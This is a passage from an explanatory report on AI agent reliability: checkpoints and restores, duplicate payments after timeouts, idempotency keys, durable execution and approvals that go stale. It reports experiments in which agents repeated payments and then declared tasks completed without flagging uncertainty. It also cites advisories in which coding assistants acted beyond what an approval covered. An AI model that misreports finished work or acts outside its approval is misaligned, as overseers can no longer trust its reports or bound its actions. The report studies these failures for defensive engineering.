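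The kernel's database may hold drafts, rejected changes and diagnostic records alongside the accepted state. A single record, called the head, identifies the current version, and a stored object is authoritative only if it is reachable from the head. A rejected change can therefore stay in the database without affecting the agent.

Models, tools and people cannot move the head themselves. They submit proposals, which He and Yu write as

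τ = (pid, target, expected, ops, a, req)

The proposal has an identifier (pid) and specifies the line of state it would change (target) and the exact head its author was working from (expected). The remaining parts are the changes to the state (ops), any changes to permissions (a) and the evidence the kernel must have before it decides (req).

Naming the exact predecessor prevents a slow process from overwriting newer work. Suppose a summariser starts compacting the history from head 40, and the manager's withdrawal becomes head 41 before the summary is finished. The summary names head 40 as its predecessor, so the kernel rejects it and the summariser has to start again from head 41. Without this check, the summary, which doesn't include the withdrawal, could replace the state that records it.

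The kernel also checks permission against the old state. If Γ stands for the permissions now in force, the order is:

1. Authorize(Γ, τ)
2. Γ′ = F(Γ, a)

The kernel calculates the new permissions, Γ′, only after the proposal passes under the old ones, Γ, so a change cannot authorise itself. If a sub-agent proposes a single change that gives it the right to approve payments and also approves one, the kernel checks the proposal against Γ and refuses all of it, even though the payment would be valid under Γ′.

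Every valid submission ends in one of four outcomes:

- *Commit.* The kernel installs the new state, the new permissions and a receipt together, and moves the head.
- *Reject.* The proposal has failed a check permanently.
- *Quarantine.* The kernel keeps the proposed state for examination, but out of reach of the head.
- *Defer.* Evidence that the kernel needs is unavailable.

Each identifier's outcome is final. If the connection drops before the answer arrives, the proposer looks up the identifier instead of submitting the change again.

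He and Yu treat restoring an old checkpoint as one more change:

X′ = Restore(X_current, X_checkpoint), Γ′ = Γ_current

A restore creates a new state that follows the current head in the history. This state takes selected contents from the checkpoint but keeps current permissions and revocations, so the restore cannot reactivate a cancelled credential. This works only if the system stores permissions separately from the agent's notes, because restoring a memory file would also restore any approval recorded only in that file.

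To test the rules, He and Yu wrote a small executable model of the kernel and had a program explore everything that could happen in it within seven steps. The program reached 2,808,230 distinct states, and none violated the encoded rules. The model also rejected 395,905 proposals that lacked permission. The search was exhaustive within those limits, so it is much stronger evidence than a few million random tests would be.

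However, the model covers only one line of state, 13 proposal identifiers and three possible writers, and it would miss a fault that takes eight steps to appear. It treats a commit as instantaneous, so it doesn't cover database crashes halfway through a write or network splits. The evaluation did not include a working agent. The kernel cannot check whether a memory is true, or make a bank payment part of its own transaction.

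Its guarantees assume that every write goes through the kernel and that the kernel has up-to-date revocations when it commits. If another service holds the revocations, the kernel may act on a slightly old copy.

### What a checkpoint leaves out

In most rollbacks, a user or harness restores a checkpoint because the agent has crashed or made a mistake, and no attack is involved. Rollback is a neglected subject. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed offered any way to do it.

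Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save and restore agents. Some save what the framework manages, such as the conversation and the list of finished tasks. Others save the project files the agent is working on. The most thorough save a whole virtual machine, including its running programs. None of them saves the outside world, so a restored run combines three things:

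restored run = (saved parts as they were, unsaved parts as they happen to be, outside world as it is now)

After a partial restore, each part of the state can be genuine even though the parts never existed together. In an example from the paper, a coding agent removes malware from a project, scans the cleaned files and records that they passed. A restore then brings back the infected files but leaves the scan result in place, and the agent releases the infected project as verified. Some products make partial restores easy. Cline, a coding agent, lets users restore the files without the task history, or the history without the files.

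Wu and colleagues call the missing property execution continuity, meaning that the facts, decisions and effects a run carries across a restore all fit into one history that could have happened without the restore.

To see how often restores break this, they ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. They restored each run to a randomly chosen checkpoint and looked for five kinds of failure.

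| Failure | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the agent needs | A note that a file passed its check survives, but the file itself has reverted | 67% |
| The saved parts come from different moments | The test result is from after a repair and the files are from before it | 28% |
| The outside world has changed | A saved list of recipients includes someone who has since left the company | 11% |
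| The agent takes a different path the second time | A random test misses the fault it found before | 68% |
| The agent loses its record of an outside action | The agent creates a second credential and leaves the first one active and untracked | 2% |

The researchers forced a restore in every run and counted any mismatch that could change a task's outcome, so these figures do not mean that two-thirds of restores do damage. The 2% is low mainly because few of the benchmark tasks did anything lasting outside the agent's own environment, and it is therefore weak evidence about agents that pay invoices.

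The results clearly depended on what each system saved. E2B, which saves the files and memory of a whole virtual machine, had no cases of missing or mismatched internal state, but it could still restore an agent into an outside world that had changed.

Saved text can also cause problems when its meaning depends on when it is read. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 such expressions in the agents' saved state, including "now" and "current state". If the invoice agent's notes from Monday refer to "the current supplier list" and the agent is restored on Wednesday, it can apply Monday's decisions to Wednesday's list. Wu and colleagues recommend recording the actual date, object or version instead.

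Saving an agent's state at the right moment is not enough to protect its actions on outside systems. Wu and colleagues tested 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the action and the save. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted before saving, because it had no record of the action and could repeat it, and in 93 when it saved first, because the saved state listed an action that had never happened. The service that carries out the action also has to help, for example by recognising a repeated request from its idempotency key.

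### Repeated payments and revived approvals

Repeated requests are harder for a service to recognise when they come from an agent. When an ordinary program restarts from a checkpoint, engineers can usually make it resend the same request with the same reference number. An agent's language model writes the request again from scratch, and Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that its output can differ even with the randomness setting at zero, because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware.

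The paper's example is a $500 transfer. The agent creates a reference number and the bank makes the transfer, but the agent crashes before recording the result. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent then pays again with a new reference number, so the bank's duplicate check accepts the payment. The recipient now has $1,000, and both transfers look normal in the bank's records.

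Zheng and colleagues tried this with Claude Code, running on the open model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that checked reference numbers for duplicates. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 control runs without one.

This result differs from the 2% that Wu and colleagues found because the tests were designed differently. Zheng and colleagues placed the checkpoint just before a payment, where a restore does the most harm, whereas most of the benchmark tasks involved no such action. Neither figure is an estimate of how often deployed agents pay twice.

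Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding tools, including LangGraph, CrewAI, Claude Code and OpenClaw. They found reports of problems with every one, such as repeated tool calls, resent emails or rewinds that did not undo external changes. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. Most of the evidence comes from users' bug reports, which show that the problems are widespread across these tools but not how often they occur.

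Restoring an agent to an earlier state can lead it to reuse an approval, just as it can lead it to repeat a payment. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data, and the agent uses it. If someone then restores the agent to a point before the deletion, its state will show the approval as unused, and the agent may present it again, perhaps for a different customer.

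Whether the second attempt succeeds depends on what the receiving service checks. In the experiment, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both trials, while one that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every repeat. This is the same problem as with AGENTS.md. A valid signature does not show that an approval is still unused, so the record of its use must be kept where the restore cannot change it.

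Zheng and colleagues cite a similar case from outside the laboratory. According to a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a widely used credential store, a single-use token reappeared after someone restored the database from a snapshot.

They propose a fix, also called *ACRFence*, which would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. After a restore, a small model would compare each new request with the log:

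- If the request means the same as an earlier one, the system returns the earlier result without acting again.
- If it differs in substance, for example in the recipient, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run.
- If it would reuse a spent approval, the system warns the agent first.

Zheng and colleagues did not build or evaluate this system. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a request or be deceived. One kind of misjudgement would cause the double payment that the system is meant to prevent.

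### What a resumed run should guarantee

If every framework handled a restart in the same way, developers could at least plan for it. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, shows that they do not. The paper sets out six requirements for any framework that pauses and resumes runs:

- *Continuation.* The run continues from the last recorded state, or from an identical state rebuilt from the log.
- *No repeated effects.* Each side effect happens at most once on a given branch of the run.
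- *Fresh decisions.* If someone deliberately goes back to an approval and answers it differently, the new branch follows the new answer.
- *Valid checkpoints.* The framework refuses to save state that breaks its own format.
- *Single use.* One pause accepts one answer, and a stray copy of the answer has no effect.
- *Consistent recovery.* Two recoveries from identical records make the same decisions.

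A framework that refused to resume anything would satisfy all of these, so Khan adds that a run must eventually finish.

Khan tested five frameworks in the versions available in July 2026. The main tests replaced the language model with simple fixed steps, so chance in a model's output could not affect the results, and they counted side effects independently of the framework's own state. No two frameworks behaved alike:

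- *CrewAI* repeated a completed step after a crash, although its documentation states that restored runs continue "without re-running completed work". The final state looked correct because CrewAI had rebuilt it from the beginning. Only the separate count of side effects revealed the duplicate.
- *LangGraph* did not repeat completed work after a pause for approval, but did repeat it after a crash. It also saved invalid state without an error.
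- *LlamaIndex Workflows* repeated earlier work in one of its two methods for pausing. Its documentation warns developers about this and tells them to make that work safe to repeat.
- *pydantic-graph* could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step. It repeated nothing because it did nothing more.
- *AutoGen AgentChat* did not repeat effects after a restore, and it rejected altered state with a clear error.

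If the repeated step in the CrewAI case had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice, but the framework's state would have looked correct to anyone investigating the incident.

LangGraph also failed the requirement about fresh decisions. A test answered an approval request with "true", returned the run to the same checkpoint and then answered "false". LangGraph stored the second answer but acted on the first. This happened in all five releases that Khan checked and in all 80 runs with two live Claude models.

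The failure follows from a reasonable design choice. Networks sometimes deliver the same message twice, so LangGraph reuses the first recorded answer to make repeats harmless, but this rule also discards a real change of mind. Khan proves that no framework can handle both cases correctly unless the message carries some mark that distinguishes them. Suppose a second "yes" arrives at an approval that already has one. It may be a duplicate, which the software should ignore, or a request to run the approved branch again. If the two messages would be identical, the software can't tell them apart, and any rule it follows will be wrong in one of the cases.

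The most serious result was that one approval could trigger the same action several times if it reached several copies of a run at once. This could happen if a manager's click triggers two server processes that each resume the same paused run. LangGraph ignored the extra answer when the answers arrived one after another, but when two processes resumed at the same time, both carried out the approved action in all 10 trials. With 16 processes, one approval produced 16 actions in every trial. Afterwards, LangGraph's state recorded only one branch.

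The cause is a delay between reading the approval and recording its use. LangGraph does not finish recording the use until the approved step ends, so the approval still appears unused to any process that resumes during that step. If the step waits two seconds for a model or a payment service, the approval can be reused for about two seconds.

Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before it does anything else, and the database allows only one claim. The action then happened once in each of the 10 trials, including those with the processes on two machines. An earlier version placed the claim at the point where LangGraph saves the answer, so it detected the second process only after that process had acted.

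The repair is optional in the released software because LangGraph loads a checkpoint the same way whether a process is resuming a run or only inspecting it. With the repair switched on, a person who inspects a paused run can accidentally use up its approval unless the request is marked as an inspection.

These tests show how particular versions behave under particular conditions, and Khan makes no claim about how often the failures occur in practice. DBOS, an existing system for running programs that must survive crashes, passed every test Khan tried on the same kind of workload, but it took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long as LangGraph to respond to an approval.

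## The order of events and actions of unknown outcome

Khan could tell that a framework had repeated an action because a separate counter recorded every effect as it happened. An agent at work has no such counter and must judge only from the replies it received whether a payment went out, and whether that was before or after the manager changed her mind. The company's auditor has more logs on Wednesday, but they come from several machines and may conflict.

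### What it means for one event to come first

A single log puts its own entries in order, but a run that involves an agent, a sub-agent and a bank has no single log. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, gave an exact definition of order for such cases. He treats each participant as a process whose own events form a sequence. Sending a message is an event, and so is receiving one. Event a "happened before" event b, written a → b, in these cases and no others:

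- Both belong to the same process, and a comes earlier in it.
- a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
- Some event c lies between them, so that a → c and c → b.

If neither a → b nor b → a holds, the two events are concurrent, which means only that neither could have influenced the other. They may have happened hours apart. Strictly, the sequence of a run is the → relation between its events. This relation is a partial order because it leaves some pairs unordered.

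Lamport also gave a way to number the events. Each process keeps a counter, called a logical clock, and follows two rules:

1. It raises its counter between any two of its own events.
2. It attaches the counter's value to every message it sends. On receiving a message, a process moves its own counter past the attached value, and never moves it back.

Under these rules, if a → b, then a has the lower number. Here is part of the invoice run, with all three counters starting at 0. The letters are only labels.

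| | Event | Process | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent sends the sub-agent a list of invoices to pay | Agent | 1 |
| B | The sub-agent receives the list | Sub-agent | 2 |
| C | The sub-agent asks the bank to pay 480 euros | Sub-agent | 3 |
| D | The bank receives the request | Bank | 4 |
| E | The bank makes the payment | Bank | 5 |
| F | The agent receives the manager's withdrawal | Agent | 2 |
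| G | The agent tells the sub-agent to stop | Agent | 3 |
| H | The sub-agent receives the order to stop | Sub-agent | 4 |

A chain of messages runs from A to E, so the agent handed over the list before the bank paid. No chain connects F and E in either direction, so the withdrawal and the payment are concurrent. F has the lower number, but this doesn't mean the withdrawal came first. An event always gets a lower number than the events it leads to, but concurrent events can also have different numbers.

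No numbering scheme can always give concurrent events the same number. D and E are both concurrent with F, so both would need the same number as F, but E must have a higher number than D because D → E.

To put the withdrawal and the payment in order, the company would need a message that connects them. If the agent had also sent the withdrawal to the bank, the bank's own log would show whether it arrived before or after the payment. (Whether the payment was still permitted is a separate matter, which depends on when a withdrawal is supposed to take effect.)

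### Timestamps and transcripts

Most logs also record the time of day, but timestamps from two machines can't establish which event came first if the clocks may differ by more than the gap between the recorded times. Suppose the agent's server recorded the withdrawal at 23:14:07 and the bank recorded the payment at 23:14:09. If the two clocks can differ by three seconds, the payment may have come first.

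Lamport worked out how closely clocks must agree before an effect can never carry an earlier time than its cause:

ε / (1 − κ) ≤ μ

Here ε is the largest difference between any two clocks, κ is the largest error in how fast a clock runs, and μ is less than the shortest time a message takes between processes. The condition guarantees the correct order only for events that could have influenced each other. Two unconnected events that happen closer together than ε can still appear in the wrong order. Clocks also need regular correction. Lamport puts the error of a typical crystal clock at no more than one part in a million, or just under a tenth of a second a day.

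It also matters which event a timestamp marks. A timestamp on the manager's withdrawal could mark when she sent it, when the server received it or when the model read it. If the agent was waiting on a slow tool call, the model may have read the withdrawal several minutes after the server received it.

Messages sent outside the system can also cause events to be ordered wrongly. In Lamport's example, a person issues a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who issues a second request on a different computer. The second request can get the lower timestamp, because the system has no record of the call. The same could happen if the manager phoned a colleague, who then blocked the supplier in the bank's web portal. Lamport suggests that the caller give the friend the first request's timestamp, so that the friend can have the second request marked as later. His other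 remedy is to use well-synchronised physical clocks.

An agent's transcript shows text in the order the harness added it to the context. A tool call's result appears when the reply comes back, but the action may have happened well before then, or may not have happened yet.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) includes a trace showing how far the two orders can diverge. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to announce a software release on a simulated LinkedIn, but its request timed out. It listed the recent posts, posted the announcement again, opened a ticket, sent an email and reported the task as completed. The original request took effect 90 simulated seconds after the agent sent it, so the announcement went up twice. The transcript contains the request, the timeout and the successful repeat, but not the original post going up.

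### What a timeout leaves open

A timeout tells an agent only that no answer arrived in the time allowed. Lamport observed that nothing but elapsed time distinguishes a process that has failed from one that is pausing, so a timeout is a guess about how long is too long. When the sub-agent's payment request times out, there are three possibilities:

- The bank never carried out the request.
- The bank made the payment, but its confirmation got lost on the way back. Engineers call this a lost acknowledgement.
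- The request is still on its way, or waiting in a queue, and the bank will pay later.

Li calls these states observation-equivalent because the agent sees the same timeout in each and gets the same answer from every check it makes before the payment becomes visible. The agent can therefore look for more evidence by checking, waiting or asking a person, or choose an action that is safe in all three cases.

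A server error can be just as ambiguous, because a service can return HTTP 500, the general code for an internal failure, after carrying out the action. A timeout on a batch of requests may mean that only some of them went through. The most awkward case is duplicate delivery, which produces no error. Some networks resend a message if its delivery isn't acknowledged, so the bank may receive one request twice and pay twice, while the agent sees an ordinary confirmation.

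After a timeout, a careful person would check the account and pay again only if the payment was missing. This works if the bank never carried out the request. It also works if only the confirmation was lost, as long as the account statement is up to date. It can fail if the request is still on its way, because the first payment may go through after the check.

### Why checking first cannot guarantee a single payment

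Li proves that no amount of care in checking solves this problem. Suppose the bank accepts no idempotency keys, and the sub-agent's request for 480 euros times out at time t₀. The proof compares two worlds. In one, the bank never carries out the request. In the other, the bank carries it out late, at t₀ + δ. There are two more quantities:

- T is the time within which the agent is certain to finish the job if the request was lost.
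- λ is the delay before a payment shows up in the statement.

The argument then has four steps:

1. In the world where the request was lost, the supplier gets paid only if the agent sends it again. An agent that always finishes the job must therefore do so by t₀ + T.
2. In the world where the request is late, the payment stays invisible until t₀ + δ + λ. Until then, every check gives the same answer as in the other world.
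3. If δ is greater than T + λ, the agent has seen exactly the same things in both worlds when it decides to pay again. Its decision depends only on what it has seen, so it pays again in the second world too.
4. The original request then goes through at t₀ + δ, and the supplier has 960 euros.

Suppose the agent always settles an unanswered payment within 10 minutes and the statement is two minutes behind. Any request that goes through more than 12 minutes after the timeout will cause a double payment. Waiting longer raises this limit but does not remove it. A more capable model has the same problem, because the proof covers every way of choosing actions from observations, including random ones.

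An agent can avoid this problem by not guaranteeing that it will finish the job. If it stops and asks a person to find out what happened, it avoids a second payment, but the supplier may have to wait.

The agent can also avoid this problem if it knows Δ, the longest time a request can stay in flight. It then waits until t₀ + Δ + λ, checks once, and pays again only if the payment is missing. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

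### Why an idempotency key is enough

An idempotency key is a label that the client sends with a request so that the service carries out the request only once, even if it arrives several times. Li's second proof assumes that the service executes the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome when a key arrives again, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent can then simply keep sending the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement.

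Every copy of the request carries the same key, including any copy still in transit, so at most one can take effect. The agent keeps resending the request until it receives an acknowledgement, so at least one copy does take effect, and the payment happens exactly once.

Suppose the sub-agent labels its request "invoice-4471", gets no answer and sends it again:

| What happened to the original request | What follows | Payments |
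|---|---|---|
| The bank never carried it out | The bank pays when the repeat arrives | 1 |
| The bank paid and the confirmation got lost | The bank answers the repeat with the stored confirmation | 1 |
| It is still on its way | The bank pays on the repeat and ignores the original when it arrives | 1 |
| The network delivered it twice | The bank pays on one copy and ignores the others | 1 |

The agent no longer needs to find out which row it is in.

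The proof works only while the service is still storing the key, and real services limit how long they do so. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company stores the first result for each key and returns it for every repeat. It may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and a request that reuses a deleted key counts as new. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes for that billing service. A run that lasts for days can outlast both windows. If the invoice run resumed on Wednesday evening and resent a request from Tuesday afternoon, a service with Stripe's rule could pay the invoice again.

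The client also has to keep the key the same, which the restored agents in Zheng and colleagues' test failed to do. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key in software instead:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

This takes the choice away from the model, but the key still changes if the model words the payload differently on the retry or if the retry falls into the next time interval. A key based on the invoice number avoids both problems, but it would also block a legitimate second instalment on the same invoice, so someone has to decide what counts as the same payment. As a safeguard, Stripe returns an error if a known key arrives with different details.

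For services without keys, Mansoor and colleagues fall back on checking before each retry, which they describe as best effort. No finished standard yet lets an agent send a key to any web service in the same way. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes one, but it was still a draft in October 2026.

### What agents did in the experiment

Li tested how current agents handle these problems in LIMBO, a sandbox with six simulated services for social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. One of its twelve tasks resembles the invoice run, with the agent charging two or three customers and then notifying the finance department. Software injects a chosen fault at a chosen request, and a separate ledger counts every action that takes effect. A duplicate charge still counts after a refund, because the customer was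 charged twice.

The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models. Most ran in a minimal harness, and others ran in a production harness (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes or Codex CLI). The table shows how often the models duplicated an action in the minimal harness. The six frontier models include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the two weaker models are GPT-5.4-mini and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

| What happened to the request | Frontier models | Weaker models |
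|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the confirmation got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service carried it out, but reported an internal error | 8% | 47% |
| The service carried it out 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

The ninth model, GPT-4.1, is not in the pooled figures because it completed only part of the design.

After a lost confirmation, the frontier models nearly always checked before trying again. This failed when the request was still in flight, because the check found nothing and the agent repeated the action. Some agents waited before retrying, but usually for the wrong length of time. They waited out the documented delay for new entries to appear, but started counting at the error, before the original request had gone through. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the action duplicated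 it.

GPT-6 Astra did best on late requests, with duplicates in 25% of episodes, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. Agents that never repeated the request almost always avoided a duplicate. Rather surprisingly, agents duplicated actions less often when they had no way to check an action's outcome (13%) than when they had an up-to-date list (28%) or an outdated one (31%). Frontier agents usually asked the human operator when they had nothing to check, but trusted the list when one was available.

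Li also calculated each factor's share of the variation in duplicates that a statistical model could explain. For faults that an immediate check can resolve, the choice of AI model accounted for 53%. For late and repeated requests, the service's rules, such as whether it accepted keys, accounted for 81%, and the choice of AI model for 8%.

#### Adding keys, waiting and retrying

In the original sandbox, only billing and one social media platform accepted keys. Li then changed the rules so that every action that could cause a duplicate accepted a key, and reran four of the models. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of episodes with a fault, just from reading about them in the tool descriptions.

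In 432 cases with late requests, the agent repeated the request under its original key, and none produced a duplicate. The duplicates came from 58 other cases. In 56 of them, the agent had sent the first request without a key. In the other two, it made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

A key has no effect if the service ignores it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) attached keys to the requests of agents running on two small Llama models, but only three of the 12 test tasks used services that recognised them. Duplicates disappeared in those three tasks, but across all 12 they fell only from 53% to 45% of trials, a difference that could be due to chance. In five tasks where the server did nothing to prevent repeats, every retry after a lost confirmation caused a duplicate, with or without a key.

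Li also measured how well waiting works. When requests were always 90 seconds late and the software waited two minutes before checking, the action ran exactly once in 99% of episodes. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour achieved this in 84% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes. Software that automatically attached a key to every action achieved it in 94% of episodes, in a minute and a half.

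Some common precautions made things worse. Many software libraries automatically resend a failed request before the model sees any error. With automatic resending on, the share of episodes with a single execution fell from 72% to 50%.

A protective layer advertised as checking before any retry also backfired for GPT-6 Sol. The model asked the operator less often and relied instead on the check, which couldn't detect requests in flight. Its duplicate rate for late requests rose from 50% to 71%. The production harnesses made almost no difference, with duplicate rates of 27% to 30%, compared with 26% in the minimal harness.

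Agents rarely reported what had gone wrong. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these episodes, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. The manager in the invoice example could well have received a report on Tuesday evening that everything was paid and in order.

#### What a simulated sandbox leaves uncertain

The experiment shows what agents do after a particular fault, but not how often such faults occur. Li chose the 90-second delay and the spread of delays in the waiting test. If real payment services usually finish within a second or two of a timeout, a check will catch most late payments and the 56% figure will overstate the danger.

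The 74% figure depends even more on the sandbox. Five of the six frontier models scored exactly 74% and the other scored 75%, so the figure seems to reflect how many of the simulated actions lacked protection. A company whose services all accept keys should see far fewer duplicates, and one that works mostly through email might see more.

Other features of the test may have made the results better than they would be in ordinary use. Every instruction ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check can resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late requests. The simulated operator always told the truth and normally answered after 15 simulated minutes. The longest task involved about ten actions, so agents had little opportunity to lose track of an earlier timeout through compaction.

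None of this affects the two proofs, which hold for any service that meets their conditions.

### Replaying a run after a crash

In the invoice example, the harness also crashes on Tuesday afternoon, and its replacement must work out which steps are finished. Durable execution does this from a log. The software records each step's result as the run proceeds. After a crash, it reruns the program from the beginning, using the recorded results instead of repeating those steps.

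Temporal, a company that sells such a system, divides a program into two parts. The workflow is the code that decides what happens next, and activities are the steps that deal with the outside world, such as calling a model or a bank. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* describes a recovery roughly as follows:

1. While the run proceeds, a central service records each activity the workflow asks for and, once the activity finishes, its result. This record is the event history.
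2. The machine running the workflow crashes. After a timeout, 10 seconds by default, the central service offers the work to another machine.
3. The new machine runs the workflow code from the start with the original input. Whenever the code asks for an activity that the history lists as finished, it receives the stored result, and the activity does not run again.
4. When the code gets past the last recorded event, activities run for real again.

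Replay works only if the workflow code requests the same activities in the same order as in the original run. Temporal gives the example of a program that draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is 50 or more. If the program draws 84 in the original run but 14 during the replay, it skips the wait, so its next request does not match the history and the replay cannot continue.

A language model causes the same difficulty because it may give different answers to the same prompt. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that a hosted model's output can vary with rounding differences in the hardware and with the number of requests the provider processes together, and that some frontier models do not accept a setting for randomness. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed did produce exactly the same output again, but few companies run their agents that way.

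The replay must therefore reuse the model's recorded output. Temporal (2025), in a blog post on AI agents, gives the example of a travel agent that books flights to Whistler in Canada and then crashes before finding a hotel. If the restarted program asks the model for a new plan, it may book flights to Japan. With the recorded plan, it looks for a hotel in Whistler.

A less obvious version of this problem could arise in the invoice run if the model had divided the invoices into batches before the crash. If it divided them again during the replay, it might group them differently, and the bank's stored confirmation for "batch 2" would then apply to the wrong invoices.

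Other systems follow the same rule. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returns recorded model replies without contacting the provider and recorded tool results without running the tool, up to a chosen point in the run. At that point it makes one real call to the model, and everything afterwards is live. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each reply under a fingerprint of the request that produced it. Its strict mode also compares the replay with the log event by event and stops at the first difference. This can expose, for example, code that reads the current time.

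Durable execution still leaves the gap that Wu and colleagues tested, between performing an action and saving its result. If the machine crashes in that gap, the system runs the activity again. This is another lost acknowledgement, here between the machine that acted and the log. Temporal's *Activity Definition* states that the system will observe an activity as completed exactly once, but that the activity may run several times.

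Temporal again recommends an idempotency key, which the called service has to enforce. It suggests combining the run and activity identifiers, since these stay the same when the system retries. This protects against the system's own retries, but probably not against the model's. If a payment times out and the model issues it again, the workflow schedules a new activity with a new identifier, so the bank receives a new key. A key based on the invoice number would cover both cases.

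When a service does not accept keys, the developer has to risk either repeating an action or leaving it undone. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers both options in its durable execution software. By default, a step starts without waiting for its start to be recorded in the log, and an interrupted step runs again. With the "at-most-once" setting, the software waits for that record before running the step. For a payment without a key, the default could pay the supplier twice, while "at-most-once" could leave the supplier unpaid until someone notices.

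## Permission that outlives its reason

A restarted run can use a log like Temporal's to work out which steps are finished, but not whether anyone still wants the remaining ones. If the finance manager withdraws her approval for a payment while the harness is down, the restarted run can recover every step correctly and still make the payment.

An agent has continuity of authority if the permission for each action still holds when the action takes effect, not just when the run began or when the agent planned the action. Checking permission once at the start often worked for human users because a person who hears that a project is cancelled usually stops working on it, whereas an agent continues until something stops it.

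### Four records that are easy to confuse

| Record | Question | Who usually keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Can the run continue from where it stopped? | The harness |
| Credential | Will a service accept this token or key? | The service that issued it |
| Policy | Do the current rules allow this request? | The company's access-control system |
| Approved task | Does the person who asked for the work still stand behind it? | Often no system at all |

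Suppose a manager gives an agent a three-week project. The agent reads her calendar, writes to vendors on her behalf and drafts approvals in her name. In week two she leaves the company, which closes her accounts and forwards her email to a colleague. The agent's own session and tokens still work, and company policy still allows agents to email vendors, so it keeps negotiating in her name.

It is unclear whether the approval has ended. If she approved the work as head of a department, her successor may want it to continue. But someone has to decide, and nothing in the session, the tokens or the policy prompts anyone to do so.

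### Does resuming a run show that it is still permitted?

The case for keeping these records apart rests on a short argument:

1. When a harness resumes a run, this shows only that the run's stored state survived.
2. An approval can end through an event that the harness never sees.
3. A resumed run is therefore no evidence that the approval still stands.

A successful resume is evidence of permission only if the harness looks up the approval before resuming. Engineers could build a harness that does this, but some common tools skip the check even when they carry out an approved action. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found that the approval feature of LangChain, a widely used agent framework, runs an approved action without rereading the approval or the outside state. OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, does the same.

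The second premise is easy to overstate. Some withdrawals reach the harness, such as when a user presses "stop" in the agent's own window. Others happen elsewhere, such as when a reviewer freezes a code branch or another team closes the security incident the agent was investigating. The argument requires only that some withdrawals happen elsewhere.

The conclusion can still seem too strong. People seldom withdraw approvals overnight, so a run that resumes in the morning probably is still permitted. That is true, but the resume adds nothing to the probability, because the harness would have resumed just as readily after a withdrawal it had not seen:

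P(run resumes | approval stands) = P(run resumes | approval withdrawn unseen)

A more practical objection is that short-lived credentials already require a fresh check. If a token lasts an hour, the agent must renew it every hour, and the issuer can refuse. This works when the issuer has a record of the change. If the company had tied the agent's tokens to the departed manager's account, closing the account could have stopped the agent within an hour.

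An issuer can renew a token without checking whether anyone still wants the task done. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp) points out that refreshing a token at 3 am does not renew the approval for a task set up at 9 am. Short token lifetimes provide regular opportunities to check the approval, but someone has to record its current status where the issuer can read it. Expiry also does not stop a payment already in a bank's queue if the bank does not check the token again.

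### Time of check and time of use

Security engineers call the underlying fault a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Software checks a condition, the condition changes, and the software acts on the old result.

In *After 'Allow'*, Muro gives the example of an agent that prepares a $42,000 payment to a supplier. The invoice matches the order, the account is verified and the payment passes every check. Three minutes later, the company places the supplier under fraud review. Two minutes after that, the queued payment goes out, based on an approval that was correct when it was given five minutes earlier.

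Muro's test for whether to reconsider a decision is whether it depended on the thing that changed, since reconsidering every decision after every change would be impractical. The supplier could move its headquarters, replace its chief executive and rebrand without affecting the payment, but a single field changing to "fraud hold" should stop it. Someone therefore has to write down in advance what each approval depends on. In *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, Haryanto proposes having software track these dependencies. When a fact behind a planned action changes, the system marks the action as stale, and the agent has to work it out again. The design exists only on paper, and Haryanto accepts that it would make agents slower.

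Stale approvals have caused faults in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for since-fixed faults in which the coding tools Cursor or Claude Code, or the assistant OpenClaw, acted outside the scope of an approval. In five of them, the approval still applied after something had changed. In one OpenClaw fault, for example, an approval to run a script could still be used after the script's contents had changed. In the other 12, the approval had never covered the action, in one case because the screen omitted some of the command's arguments. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common either fault is across products.

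### When nobody is behind the task any more

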